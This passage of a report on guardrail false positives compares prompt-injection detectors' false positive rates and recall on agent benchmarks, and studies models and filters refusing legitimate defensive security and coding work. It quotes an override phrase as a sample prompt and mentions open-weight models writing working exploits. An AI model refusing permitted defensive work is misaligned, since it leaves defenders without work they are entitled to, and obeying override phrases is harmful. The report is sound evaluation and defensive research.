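Some of these false positives can be avoided without changing the detector. Liu removed the field names from a larger set of AgentDojo outputs, so that PIGuard received only the values. Its FPR fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while the share of attacks it detected stayed about the same, at 73% to 74%. An operator could remove the field names from the detector's copy only and still give the agent the full record. The exception is data whose field names outsiders can choose, because the detector would then not check text that an attacker may have written.

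Sheltron, another of the fifteen, accepts a label for the text's source. With the label "other", Sheltron flagged 28.6% of the harmless AgentDojo outputs and 85.6% of those from τ-bench. When Liu labeled the same outputs as tool results, the two rates dropped to 10.6% and 4.4%. An operator who left the label as "other" might have concluded that the detector was unusable.

More context can also increase false positives. Giving Sheltron the user's request along with the output raised its false positive rate on τ-bench from 4.4% to 69.7%. Its documentation doesn't describe this use, so the combined input was probably unlike anything in its training data.

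### What detectors with few false positives still catch

A low FPR is useful only if the detector also catches attacks, since a detector that never flags anything has an FPR of zero. Liu inserted known attacks into the tool outputs, set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless outputs, and measured recall. The table also includes BIPIA, the benchmark of emails, tables and coding answers on which PIGuard performs so well.

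| Detector | Recall on AgentDojo | Recall on τ-bench | Recall on BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

On agent data, an operator can largely avoid the trade-off between false positives and missed attacks by choosing a different detector. Horizon-Labs, Wolf Defender and both versions of Prompt Guard 2 have very low false positive rates and catch more than half of the attacks on both agent benchmarks. Raising a detector's threshold in response to complaints about false positives can make it miss nearly all attacks. At its default threshold, ProtectAI v2 catches 59% of AgentDojo attacks and flags 20% of the harmless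 outputs in the same set. With the threshold raised to bring the false positive rate down to 1%, it catches almost no attacks.

Liu attributes these differences to the form of the training data. PIGuard's training set includes 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, which explains its BIPIA score. Horizon-Labs trained its detector on structured tool outputs with planted instructions. It drew planted instructions from public datasets, and a search of those datasets found none of the three benchmarks' attacks.

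The BIPIA column is the best argument for accepting some false positives, because every detector in the table except PIGuard misses most of those attacks at an FPR of 1%. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), one of several studies to look at why, reports near-zero scores from Prompt Guard 2 and ProtectAI v2 for planted instructions that sound harmless. Liu's recall figures are also optimistic, because real attackers adapt and because Liu chose each threshold on the same harmless outputs used to test it. If an agent can spend money or change production systems, its operator might reasonably prefer a lower threshold and more interruptions. Limiting what the agent can do after reading untrusted text would be better still, because it doesn't depend on recognizing the attack.

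### Prompts that discuss security

An analyst also writes her own messages, which are full of words like "injection" and "payload". Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested seven detectors on 1,472 harmless prompts about topics such as security, system prompts and model behavior. They trained three of the detectors themselves and used the other four as released. They took 872 of the prompts from public collections, selecting by topic, and wrote the other 600 to resemble attacks as closely as possible while remaining harmless. One prompt is a question about why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky.

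| Detector | FPR on public prompts | FPR on written prompts | FPR on both | FPR after reformatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency model (own) | 46.2% | 33.2% | 40.9% | 79.2% |
| DistilBERT (own) | 46.1% | 48.4% | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| DeBERTa-v3 (own) | 31.4% | 48.1% | 38.3% | 81.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 8.3% | 41.0% | 21.6% | 45.3% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 82.5% | 77.3% | 80.4% | 100.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.2% | 22.3% | 15.1% | 33.2% |
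| Llama Guard 3-1B | 23.7% | 9.7% | 18.0% | 22.2% |

The DeBERTa-v3 detector had a false positive rate of only 1.2% on ordinary prompts, so a standard test would not have revealed these results. Prompt Guard 2 flagged almost none of Liu's tool outputs but a tenth of the public security prompts. An operator who screens both an analyst's questions and her logs needs to test the detector on both kinds of text.

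The last column of the table covers harmless structured inputs. Shire and Kim reformatted 333 of the harmless prompts in three ways: as a value in a JSON record, padded with surrounding text, and after a prefix that resembles a system instruction. DeBERTa-v3 flagged 72% of the JSON versions, 80% of the padded ones and 92% of those with the prefix. These prompts were already about security, so the 72% doesn't apply to JSON in general. But the same detector flagged 38% of the full set without a JSON wrapper, which suggests that the wrapper makes it more likely to flag a borderline prompt.

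All of these are stress sets, in which Shire and Kim selected or wrote the prompts to provoke false positives. They warn that the results don't estimate a detector's false positive rate on real traffic. A security team's messages resemble these prompts more than a shop's customer questions do, but nobody has measured how closely.

Guardrails can also block harmless requests about code. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* reports tests, completed before 10 March 2025, of 1,000 harmless prompts on three unnamed cloud platforms with every filter at its strictest setting. The input filters blocked 1, 6 and 131 prompts, respectively. All seven prompts blocked on the first two platforms were requests to review ordinary code, as were 25 of those blocked on the third. The third platform also blocked 95 math questions.

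The same filters caught 53%, 91% and 92% of 123 jailbreak prompts. The first platform had only one false positive but missed nearly half the attacks. The third caught two more attacks than the second but blocked 125 more harmless prompts. The platforms have probably changed since then, but the comparison shows that a stricter filter can catch many more attacks with few extra false positives, until a point where further strictness mostly blocks harmless prompts.

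Technical documentation can also trigger false positives because it consists largely of instructions. Ramakrishnan and Balaji (2025), in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, ran a filter over 500 harmless documents of the kind an agent might look up. The filter flagged 8.2%, mostly text with instruction-like language, such as descriptions of system commands. Adding further layers, including a check of the model's response, lowered the rate to 5.7%.

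### Why thresholds and extra examples fell short

Shire and Kim tried two obvious remedies on the detectors they had trained. The first was to move the threshold. They wanted an FPR of at most 10% on the public security prompts and an F1 score of at least 0.95 on the ordinary test set. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They tried thresholds from 0 to 1 on five training runs of each detector, and no threshold met both conditions. Among thresholds that kept F1 at 0.95 or more, the lowest false positive rate averaged 22.6% for DeBERTa-v3, 27.7% for DistilBERT and 24.1% for the word-frequency model.

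In one run, DeBERTa-v3 scored 63% of the harmless security prompts at 0.1 or below and 32% at 0.9 or above, so raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 would remove hardly any false positives. An operator can plot the scores of known false positives to see whether a higher threshold would help. A small increase will help if the scores lie just above the threshold, but if they lie near 1, the operator needs a different detector, different training data or an exemption for the source.

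The second remedy was to retrain DeBERTa-v3 and DistilBERT with 419 additional harmless prompts full of security vocabulary. DeBERTa-v3's FPR fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the written prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public ones. DistilBERT's fell from 48.4% to 1.2% on the written prompts and from 46.1% to 39.0% on the public ones, though the drop on the public prompts was too inconsistent between runs to rely on. Adding only 100, 200 or 300 prompts made no clear difference to the FPR on the public prompts.

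The likely reason is that the additional prompts resembled the ones Shire and Kim had written, so the detectors learned to recognize that style as harmless. Prompts from real users have other features that look suspicious. Some assign the model a role or tell it to run something, and DeBERTa-v3 flagged 59% of the public prompts that did this, against 25% of the rest. The collection a prompt came from had a separate, smaller effect on whether it was flagged. Shire and Kim didn't test whether adding prompts from the public collections would have worked.

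A vendor that invents examples of harmless security work and trains on them could score very well on its own test while its customers notice no change in false positives. Real examples from the customers' work seem better, as long as the test examples come from different systems or users than the training examples.

### Which tests include harmless encoded data

The most direct evidence on base64 comes from a scanner for skill files, which contain instructions that developers install to teach a coding agent a task. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu et al., 2026) tested the scanner on 1,500 real harmless files and 150 malicious ones written for the benchmark. The pattern rules alone flagged 406 of the harmless files (27.1%). When a language model reviewed the excerpts the rules had matched, an average of 17 harmless files remained flagged (1.13%), but recall fell from 90% to 77%.

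About 13 of those 17 files contained base64 in code examples or API documentation. A rule had matched the encoded text, and the language model did not clear it because it detected no clearly harmless context. Yang and colleagues rated only about three of the 17 as severe enough to block outright, so a policy that quarantined the rest would cause fewer interruptions. Base64 was the main cause of the remaining false positives, but the FPR for files that contain it is unknown because Yang and colleagues did not report how many of the 1,500 files did.

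Evidence from classifiers of harmful content is more reassuring. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran 100 harmless prompts through Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, both in plain text and under 19 encodings and other transformations. They found little evidence that either classifier reacts to encoding itself. WildGuard flagged 45 of the 100 prompts in plain text, so anyone who tested only the encoded versions could easily have blamed the encoding. However, the prompts were short, and neither classifier is a prompt-injection detector.

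| Study | Harmless items | Base64 or hex among them? |
|---|---|---|
| Liu | 1,872 tool outputs | no |
| Shire and Kim | 1,472 security prompts | no; base64 only in attacks |
| Li and Liu | 339 sentences (NotInject) | no; base64 only in added attacks |
| Unit 42 | 1,000 prompts, some with code | none reported |
| Yang and colleagues | 1,500 skill files | yes, where the files happened to contain it |
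| Zhang and colleagues | 100 prompts | encoded versions of each prompt |
| *SingGuard-NSFA* | short phrases paired with risky ones | yes, in some pairs |

None of these studies measured how often a prompt-injection detector flags harmless logs or tool outputs that contain base64 or hex. The studies with the most realistic agent data included no encoded text, and those that did include it used text other than logs or tool outputs.

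### Building a test from real data

An operator can fill this gap with logs, tool outputs and messages that the product has already handled, if its privacy terms allow that. A random sample would consist mostly of routine lines, so it is better to sample each kind of data that users depend on separately: encoded command arguments, access tokens, hex fingerprints, URL-encoded requests, JSON records and malware samples. The operator can then report an FPR for each kind and weight each rate by that kind's share of traffic to get an overall figure.

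Including only requests that the current guardrail let through can ruin the results, because the sample then leaves out the requests most likely to trigger false positives. So can including a year of output from the nightly check in the analyst's log, which adds hundreds of nearly identical lines that are little more useful than a single one. Each job or message template should appear once, or a few times at most.

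Testers should not send real tokens or passwords to an outside detector. They can replace each one with a newly generated value of the same type and length, which preserves the form that the detector reacts to.

Two people should then label each item without seeing the detector's output or each other's labels. Shire and Kim checked 200 of their prompts this way, and the two annotators agreed on whether the prompt was harmless in 199 cases. Legitimate work that quotes an attack, such as an investigation of a phishing email, needs a separate label because better decoding won't stop the detector from blocking it. If labeling is too slow, the tester can use Liu's method of recording tool outputs from a test system that no outsider can write to.

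The test also needs attacks, or the detector with the highest threshold will always score best. If the tester uses the results to choose a threshold, they should choose it on half of the items and measure the resulting FPR and recall on the other half.

### Comparing encoded and plain versions

A high FPR on encoded logs doesn't prove that the encoding causes the false positives, since the same logs might set off the detector in plain text. To find out, the tester needs two versions of each item that differ only in the encoding. For the analyst's second log line, one version contains `Y2F0IC9ldGMvc3lzdGVtLXJlbGVhc2U=` and the other contains `cat /etc/system-release`, with the time, host and job name unchanged.

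Fingerprints and signatures have no readable plain version, so the tester can replace them with a short placeholder to see whether the string's presence affects the result. If users typically add a request such as "decode this", the tester should also try the plain version with and without that request, because the wording may cause the flag. Zhang and colleagues included such a control and found only a small effect.

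Suppose a tester runs 200 harmless pairs and gets these invented results:

| | Plain version blocked | Plain version passed |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded version blocked | 6 | 18 |
| Encoded version passed | 4 | 172 |

The FPR is 24/200 = 12% for the encoded versions and 10/200 = 5% for the plain ones, a difference of 7 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain a difference like this. It ignores the 178 pairs with the same result in both versions and uses only the 22 that changed. If encoding made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin flip. With *b* = 18 pairs blocked only when encoded and *c* = 4 blocked only when plain,

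χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = 14² / 22 ≈ 8.9

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.003. With so few changed pairs, the exact calculation is safer. The chance that 22 coin flips split 18 to 4 or more unevenly, in either direction, is 0.0043. Chance is therefore a poor explanation.

The size of the effect is more useful for a decision. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference in FPR, with *n* = 200 pairs, is

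(*b* − *c*)/*n* ± 1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n* = 7 ± 4.5 percentage points

Encoding adds between 2.5 and 11.5 points. An operator might leave the detector alone for an increase of 2.5 points, but a decoding step would clearly be worth building if the increase were 11.5. Testing more pairs would narrow the range.

The detector blocked both the encoded and plain-text versions in six pairs, so something other than the encoding is responsible, and decoding won't help. In four other pairs, it blocked only the plain-text version. The encoding may have hidden a word that the detector reacts to, so a filter that decodes its input before scanning would probably start blocking the encoded versions too.

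A language model used as a judge can also give different answers to the same input. In three runs on the same files, Yang and colleagues counted 7, 24 and 20 false positives, though an update to the model may have contributed. A tester using such a judge should first run identical inputs twice and count how many pairs of answers differ.

### Counting stopped tasks

For agents, the operator should also replay whole tasks. This means running the detector on every stored tool output from a sample of harmless tasks that the agent has already completed, then counting the tasks with at least one flag. The replay does not require calling the main model. The count may be somewhat higher than the number of tasks that would fail, because some agents can work around a missing output.

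A detector that rarely flags any single output can still stop many long tasks. The larger Prompt Guard 2 flagged 0.6% of the outputs in AgentDojo, where tasks are short, and stopped 2.1% of the tasks. An agent investigating a security incident might read forty outputs. At the same rate per output, and if flags were independent, the detector would stop about 21% of such investigations.

### When the detector flags nothing

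A test may also end without any false positives, which doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If the true FPR is *p*, the chance of seeing no flags in *n* independent harmless items is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

| Harmless items, none flagged | 95% upper bound on the FPR |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
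| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

*BACGUARD* (2026) describes a guard against unauthorized access to web applications. The guard blocked none of 1,732 harmless requests, and the paper gives an upper bound of 0.22% on the false positive rate. The formula above gives 0.17%. The published figure matches the Wilson interval, a common alternative that is slightly more cautious here. A traffic generator produced the requests, so either bound applies only to traffic of that kind.

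The items must also be independent, but outputs from the same task often aren't. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of Liu's 339 AgentDojo outputs, which gives an upper bound of 0.9% per output. It stopped none of the 97 tasks, which gives an upper bound of 3.0% per task. The per-task figure is safer for an operator who cares about finished work.

Whether a bound is low enough depends on volume. If a company's agents read 10,000 harmless tool outputs a day, a detector that flagged none of 1,000 such outputs in testing could still, within the 95% bound, produce 30 false positives a day.

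## Testing whether a model refuses defensive security work

The main model can still refuse a harmless request that passes every prompt-injection detector, or a misuse classifier can block it. Logs and tool outputs are enough to test a prompt-injection detector, but a refusal test needs whole requests because it measures whether the user gets the work done.

Early tests mostly used invented prompts. In 2024, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues included a "false refusal rate" in CyberSecEval 2, a suite of security tests for language models. This rate is the share of harmless requests that a model declines, so it is a false positive rate counted per request. Invented prompts are easy to produce, but they reflect what researchers think defenders ask.

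### Requests from a cyber defense competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) uses real requests from defenders, taken from 2,390 single-turn conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US contest in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 gave the answers. A program searched the answers for typical refusal phrases, such as "I'm unable to", and classified 291 as refusals. Campbell and colleagues counted all 291 as wrong because every request came from a sanctioned contest.

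| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| System hardening (tightening settings against attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With stated authorization | 21.8% |
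| Without stated authorization | 11.6% |

"Attack vocabulary" means any of eleven words, including "exploit", "payload", "shell" and "dump". "Stated authorization" means a phrase such as "blue team", "authorized" or "competition".

Campbell and colleagues argue that models judge a request by its resemblance to harmful ones rather than by its purpose. They say the burden of these refusals falls on defenders, since attackers can use models without guardrails. They expect that burden to grow as agents take over security work, because an agent can't rephrase a refused request the way a person can.

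### Were the compared requests equivalent?

Campbell and colleagues call the requests with and without attack vocabulary semantically equivalent, but they didn't match the requests by task. The students wrote about whatever problem they had at the time, and someone who writes "payload" probably wants something different from someone who asks how to restart a mail server. A matched test would change the attack terms and keep the task the same. Campbell and colleagues set out to do this by rewriting refused requests, but their published rewriting instruction removes only statements of authorization and keeps the attack terms. The gap between 30.5% and 11.2% is therefore a correlation, and the words themselves may explain only part of it.

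In their published example, a student wanted a "sprayer" that would try default passwords on every web application on the network, to train a team for a competition try-out. Llama refused. The refusal is a false positive because the student's purpose was legitimate, but the tool would work equally well for an intruder, and a cautious vendor might intend to refuse such a request. The 12.2% therefore includes both refusals like this one and plain errors.

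### How keywords can matter but predict little

Campbell and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen refused request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen answered one. Random guessing gives 0.5. A classifier using attack vocabulary and stated authorization reached only 0.572, although requests with attack vocabulary were refused at 2.72 times the rate of the others. A classifier using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, reached 0.827.

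The explanation is that few requests contained the words. If *w* is the share that did, the published rates give

30.5*w* + 11.2(1 − *w*) = 12.2, so *w* ≈ 0.05

That is about 120 requests, of which the models refused about 36. The other 255 or so refusals had none of the eleven words in the request. For a yes-or-no feature,

AUC = ½ + ½ × (share of refused requests with the feature − share of answered requests with it)

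which here is ½ + ½ × (0.12 − 0.04) = 0.54. A word can nearly triple the refusal rate of the requests that contain it and still be absent from seven-eighths of all refusals.

Campbell and colleagues conclude from the embeddings that models react to meaning more than to single words. That is plausible, but the result doesn't show that models ignore intent, because an embedding also captures what the user is asking for. If the models had mostly refused requests for attack tools, embeddings would predict the refusals just as well. Students may also have retried refused requests in slightly different words, and near copies in both the training and test data would make prediction easier.

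### Does stating authorization backfire?

Campbell and colleagues suggest two reasons why models refused requests more often when users said they were authorized. The statement may signal that the request is sensitive, or training may have made models more likely to refuse after such claims because attackers use false ones in jailbreaks. A simpler possibility is that students mentioned the competition mainly when asking for something that looked like an attack, as with the sprayer.

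The rewriting experiment addresses that possibility, since it keeps the task the same. With the statements of authorization removed, the group's refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. However, Campbell and colleagues describe rewriting the *refused* requests. A model's answers vary between attempts, so some would probably have succeeded on a second try without any change. If the answered requests weren't retried too, the rate could only fall. Resubmitting the refused requests unchanged would show how much of the drop was due to chance, but they report no such control. The group is also small. The published rates are consistent with roughly 130 requests, so the drop amounts to about ten refusals.

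The most striking figure in the paper is based on even less evidence. Among requests with attack vocabulary, the models refused 50.0% of those that also stated authorization and 28.7% of those that didn't. These rates are consistent with only ten requests having both features, of which the models refused five. If authorization made no difference, there would still be about a 15% chance of five or more refusals among those ten.

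### Errors in the labels

Three of the paper's authors checked the program's refusal labels by reading 200 answers. The program agreed with their majority verdict on 80% of the answers, but it labeled 50% as refusals, compared with the readers' 35%. It wrongly flagged 35 answers and missed 5 refusals.

Campbell and colleagues take this to mean that their rates are upper bounds, which doesn't necessarily follow. The program flagged only 12.2% of the full dataset, so the 200 answers must have included far more flagged ones than a simple random sample would. If the same error rates hold in the full dataset, the true number of refusals is about

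0.65 × 291 + 0.05 × 2,099 ≈ 294

which is almost exactly what the program counted. The overall rate may be about right even though a third of the flagged answers weren't refusals. This is a rough estimate, since it relies on only five missed refusals.

The comparisons between groups are less reliable. The program's patterns include "could be used for" and "potentially malicious", phrases that a good explanation of a malware sample might well contain but advice on a mail server rarely would. False labels are therefore likely to be most common for malware analysis and for requests with attack vocabulary, where the reported rates are high.

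Patterns also determined the task categories. Each request went into the first category it matched, and log analysis came last, so a question about a log that mentioned malware, a breach or a password counted as something else. The published firewall pattern includes the letters "pf", which also occur in "helpful". The 0% refusal rate for log analysis therefore covers only log questions that matched no earlier category. Campbell and colleagues don't state the size of each category in the text, so 43.8% could be 7 refusals in 16 requests (95% confidence interval about 20–70%) or 70 in 160 (about 36–52%).

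### What tests of 2026 models show

A newer study supports the log result better than the competition data does. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) had agents investigate a defaced website and a ransomware infection using Splunk, a widely used log search program. Each agent answered 31 questions three times. Claude Fable 5 had refusals in 5 of its 93 runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 2, while the three GPT-5.6 models had none. Fable 5 still earned 88% of the points.

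On a set of hacking challenges, by contrast, refusals ended all 117 of Fable 5's runs and 106 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 117. Kassianik and colleagues counted any refusal during a log investigation, but on the challenges they counted only refusals that ended in failure. The real gap in refusal rates between the two kinds of task is therefore, if anything, larger.

Models also answer most plainly harmless security questions. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Same Request, Different Boundary*, took 150 questions from a public security forum, and three experts sorted them into benign, ambiguous and high-risk. Eight models gave full help on 199 of 200 attempts at a subset of the benign questions. On the ambiguous ones, they gave full help in 301 of 400 cases (75.3%), gave partial help in 76 and refused outright in 9. The provider blocked the other 14. Counting only outright refusals would give a rate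 of about 2% and miss the other 90 cases without full help, although partial help may be the right response to an ambiguous request.

An earlier refusal in the same chat makes the next one more likely. When Yang, Hong and colleagues inserted invented refusals of the same question into the conversation, full help on ambiguous questions fell to 57.8%. Benign questions were hardly affected, with 397 of 400 getting full help. A tester should start every request in a new chat, and a user whose borderline request has been refused might do the same.

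False positives are much more common when the work involves finding vulnerabilities. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) uses 430 tasks built from known software flaws. Each agent had to find and explain a flaw in source code, then separately write a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration of the flaw) and a working exploit. The paper counts all the analysis requests and the 157 least dangerous proofs of concept as safe. Five of the seven closed models (those with private weights) refused 28% to 62% of the safe requests.

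The range of overall refusal rates, 28% to 62%, makes the models look more alike than they are. All five refused every request for a proof of concept, which looks like a deliberate policy. Those requests make up 27% of the safe requests. On the 430 requests for analysis alone, GPT-6 Astra refused 5, while Claude Opus 5.5's overall figure implies that it refused about 209, nearly half. For a defender who wants code reviewed, this difference matters far more than the difference in overall rates.

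The three open-weight models, which anyone can download, refused almost nothing. They also completed 59% to 64% of the risky requests whose results Saebo and colleagues could check, including requests for working exploits. Removing guardrails would prevent most false positives, but it calls for caution because it would also give attackers the same help.

### Most refusals now come from separate filters

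In the same tests, provider filters and fallbacks produced all but 28 of the closed models' 5,614 refusals (99.5%). A program that looks for apologetic phrases, like the one used on the competition data, could miss nearly all of these blocks. Testers should instead record the stop reason and which model answered.

Testers should also record when the block came. GPT-6.1 Sol used about 260 tokens on average before a refusal, and Claude Opus 4.8 used about 247,000, so a late block can waste hours of an agent's work. Opus 4.8 also had a higher refusal rate on the less dangerous proofs of concept (93.0%) than on the more dangerous ones (75.8%), so its filter was not tracking the experts' risk ratings.

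A model's refusal rate on one test is a poor guide to its rate on another. *MobileCybench* (2026), which has agents look for vulnerabilities and build exploits, reports provider refusals in 42 of 99 runs with Claude Opus 5 and in none of 91 with GPT-5.6 Sol. On the hacking challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol met refusals in 106 of 117 runs. The tasks and software differed, and the accounts may have had different access levels. A refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing the tasks, software, access level and test date.

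Stated authorization does not have a consistent effect on current models. Saebo and colleagues tested 50 tasks with four introductions, one of which described a client's penetration test with written authorization. The introductions hardly changed the responses of three of the five models. Opus 5.5 helped with 53.4% of safe requests without an introduction and 37.0% to 50.7% with one. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 54.5% of risky requests without an introduction and 20.8% to 50.6% with one. These are single runs, so the smaller changes may be due to chance.

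The Terra result shows why a vendor might want its models to ignore such claims, because an attacker can type the same sentence. Verifying users outside the chat avoids this problem.

### Detectors and refusals fail on different material

Prompt-injection detectors can flag a password confirmation because of its field names, but current models rarely refuse to investigate logs. An operator whose agents stop on ordinary JSON records should therefore check the detector first. If analysts are blocked when they ask about malware or vulnerabilities, the cause is more likely a misuse classifier or the model's training.

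The division isn't clean, because misuse classifiers can also react to form. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with an invented assignment task, the provider refused 34 of 36 requests to Claude Opus 5 on cybersecurity grounds, but only 11 of 36 after the identifiers in the task were renamed. This is closer to a matched wording test than the competition data, though it covers a single task.

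*Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), an audit of text watermarks, gave Claude Fable 5.1 the same forty digits with and without spaces between them. With spaces, 44% of requests led to a cyber refusal; without spaces, none did. Repeat checks in November found no refusals, so Anthropic may have changed the classifier. Programs often print hex with spaces between the bytes, so a tester should try both formats.

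### Labeling requests before judging a model

The result of a refusal test depends on which requests the tester counts as harmless. A tester who labels requests after seeing the results may be tempted to call every refused one legitimate. Even experts who label in advance sometimes disagree. In *CyberDualEval*, pairs of annotators agreed 82% of the time on whether a proof of concept was safe or risky.

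In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose labeling each request by five properties, based on what it asks for rather than its stated purpose. They had seen three leading models refuse a request to collect password files from cloud storage and delete the logs, then comply when the same request had a different introduction.

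| Property | Question | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack would fulfilling the request complete? | none to near-full automation |
| Offensive risk | How much harm could that attack do? | negligible to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | How much security expertise does the work take? | non-expert, apprentice, practitioner, expert |
| Defensive benefit | How much could it improve somebody's security? | negligible to essential |
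| Expected frequency | How often do legitimate users ask for this? | extremely rare to extremely common |

Technical complexity counts on both sides, because expert help is worth more to an inexperienced attacker and to an inexperienced defender.

Suppose an analyst has captured a PowerShell script from an infected computer. Most of it is a base64 block, with more scrambled code inside. She could make any of these requests:

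- **A:** Decode the script, explain what it does and list the addresses it contacts.
- **B:** Decode the script and return a clean, working copy to run against test machines.
- **C:** Decode the script, then scramble it in a new way that antivirus software won't recognize.

One reasonable set of labels is:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | none or almost none | meaningful | meaningful |
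| Offensive risk | low | medium | high |
| Technical complexity | practitioner | practitioner | expert |
| Defensive benefit | significant | moderate | negligible |
| Expected frequency | quite common | quite uncommon | quite uncommon |

Answering Request A adds almost nothing to an attack, because the attacker already has a working script. It greatly helps the analyst, who can then search the whole network for the addresses. Answering Request B would help her check whether her company's defenses detect the script, but it would also give anyone who found the script a tool that is easy to modify. Answering Request C would mainly help someone who wants to use the script undetected.

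Linder and colleagues give three sample policies. The strictest allows a request only if it has low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit, and the other two use all five properties. All three allow a request with A's labels and refuse one with C's, but only the most permissive allows one with B's. Refusing A is therefore an error under any of them, while the response to B shows how permissive a vendor's policy is. If a guardrail blocks all three requests, it may be reacting to the script and not to what the analyst wants done with it. Testing a version of A with the script already decoded would show whether the base64 causes the refusal.

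The labels are debatable. A single layer of base64 takes only an apprentice's skill, and a script written to disable hospital equipment would carry more risk. Linder and colleagues found that their experts disagreed about how much skill it takes to extract data from a Windows password database. They recommend using several annotators and measuring how often users make each kind of request instead of relying on experts' impressions.

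The framework also treats each request separately, but an attacker can split an attack into parts that each look like A. A vendor that watches for this may block A after a run of suspicious requests but allow it in a new chat. To measure this effect, a tester would have to replay an analyst's whole shift, in order and from one account.

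## What developers, analysts and incident responders reported in 2026

Tests provide little evidence of what guardrails interrupt in ordinary work, because researchers choose the requests. In 2026, that evidence came mostly from users who ran into a guardrail and then posted in a forum, filed a bug report or talked to a journalist. Their accounts show which kinds of work were interrupted, and sometimes which guardrail was responsible. They don't show how often this happened, because users rarely report the harmless requests that went through. Few accounts include the full prompt, so readers usually can't check whether a request was as harmless as the user remembers.

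### Software development

On 5 February, OpenAI announced safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, its most capable model for cybersecurity at the time. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explained that models had progressed from completing a few lines of code to working alone for hours or days, which could help defenders find and fix vulnerabilities faster but also brought new risks. OpenAI's systems sent requests they rated high-risk to the less capable GPT-5.2. ThreatCluster's *Launch of Cyber Safety Measures for GPT-5.3-Codex Model* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's notice, reported that the company expected little effect on users.

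A week later, a paying user came across such a switch and described it in *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News. The user had been working with GPT-5.3-Codex since the morning when it became much slower and felt different. The user turned on logging and found a response from 20:41 UTC on 12 February that carried the model name `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11`. The log identifies the model that answered, which is stronger evidence than most complaints offer. But the post doesn't describe the work, so we can't tell whether OpenAI's classifier made an error, or even whether a classifier caused the switch. Someone already verified for security work later wrote "it's back today" in the thread, which may mean that the rerouting had returned.

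In April, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which it presented as a notable improvement in advanced software engineering. Users of Cursor, a code editor that passes requests to several companies' models, soon reported blocks on routine work. In *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy*, one user reported working on an internal project with Opus 4.6 for a few weeks without trouble, then getting a usage policy error on every action with 4.7. Another user listed blocked requests in *Claude opus 4.7* (2026), such as changing a flag from true to false and writing "Hello, world!".

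The first thread is more informative because the user and project stayed the same while the model changed, so the guardrail is the likely cause. The second is harder to interpret because the user named both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 as the model, and a classifier that reads the whole conversation may have reacted to something other than the last message. In a third thread, *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, a reply written on Cursor's behalf confirmed "a lot of false positives on legit code" and blamed stricter filters in Opus 4.7. That reply carries more weight than a single complaint because Cursor handles many users' requests, but Cursor also had a reason to place the fault elsewhere.

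Some of April's refusals may not have come from a classifier. A blogger argues in rentierdigital's *Opus 4.7 Refuses to Edit Code It Just Read* that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, added three sentences of instructions to every file it read, and that helper agents took these as an order not to extend the code and stopped with a polite explanation. If the blogger is right, a looser classifier wouldn't have helped these users. The blogger also claims that every Claude Code refusal issue from April follows this pattern, which is too strong because other users reported usage policy errors that month.

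Users also reported false positives in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, Vaughan counts at least ten substantive reports on Codex's public issue tracker between April and July, and cites eight by number.

| Issue | Work that the user reported as interrupted or flagged | Date given |
|---|---|---|
| #12171 | ordinary development and internal documentation | 2026 |
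| #19533 | benign software engineering | 2026 |
| #19738 | routine system administration | 2026 |
| #22988 | normal use of a paid account, and the attempt to get verified | 2026 |
| #23381 | government development work | 19 May |
| #28015 | maintenance of a local code repository | 2026 |
| #32225 | blue-team work (defending systems) | July |
| #32468 | authorized defensive work on a local repository | 11 July |

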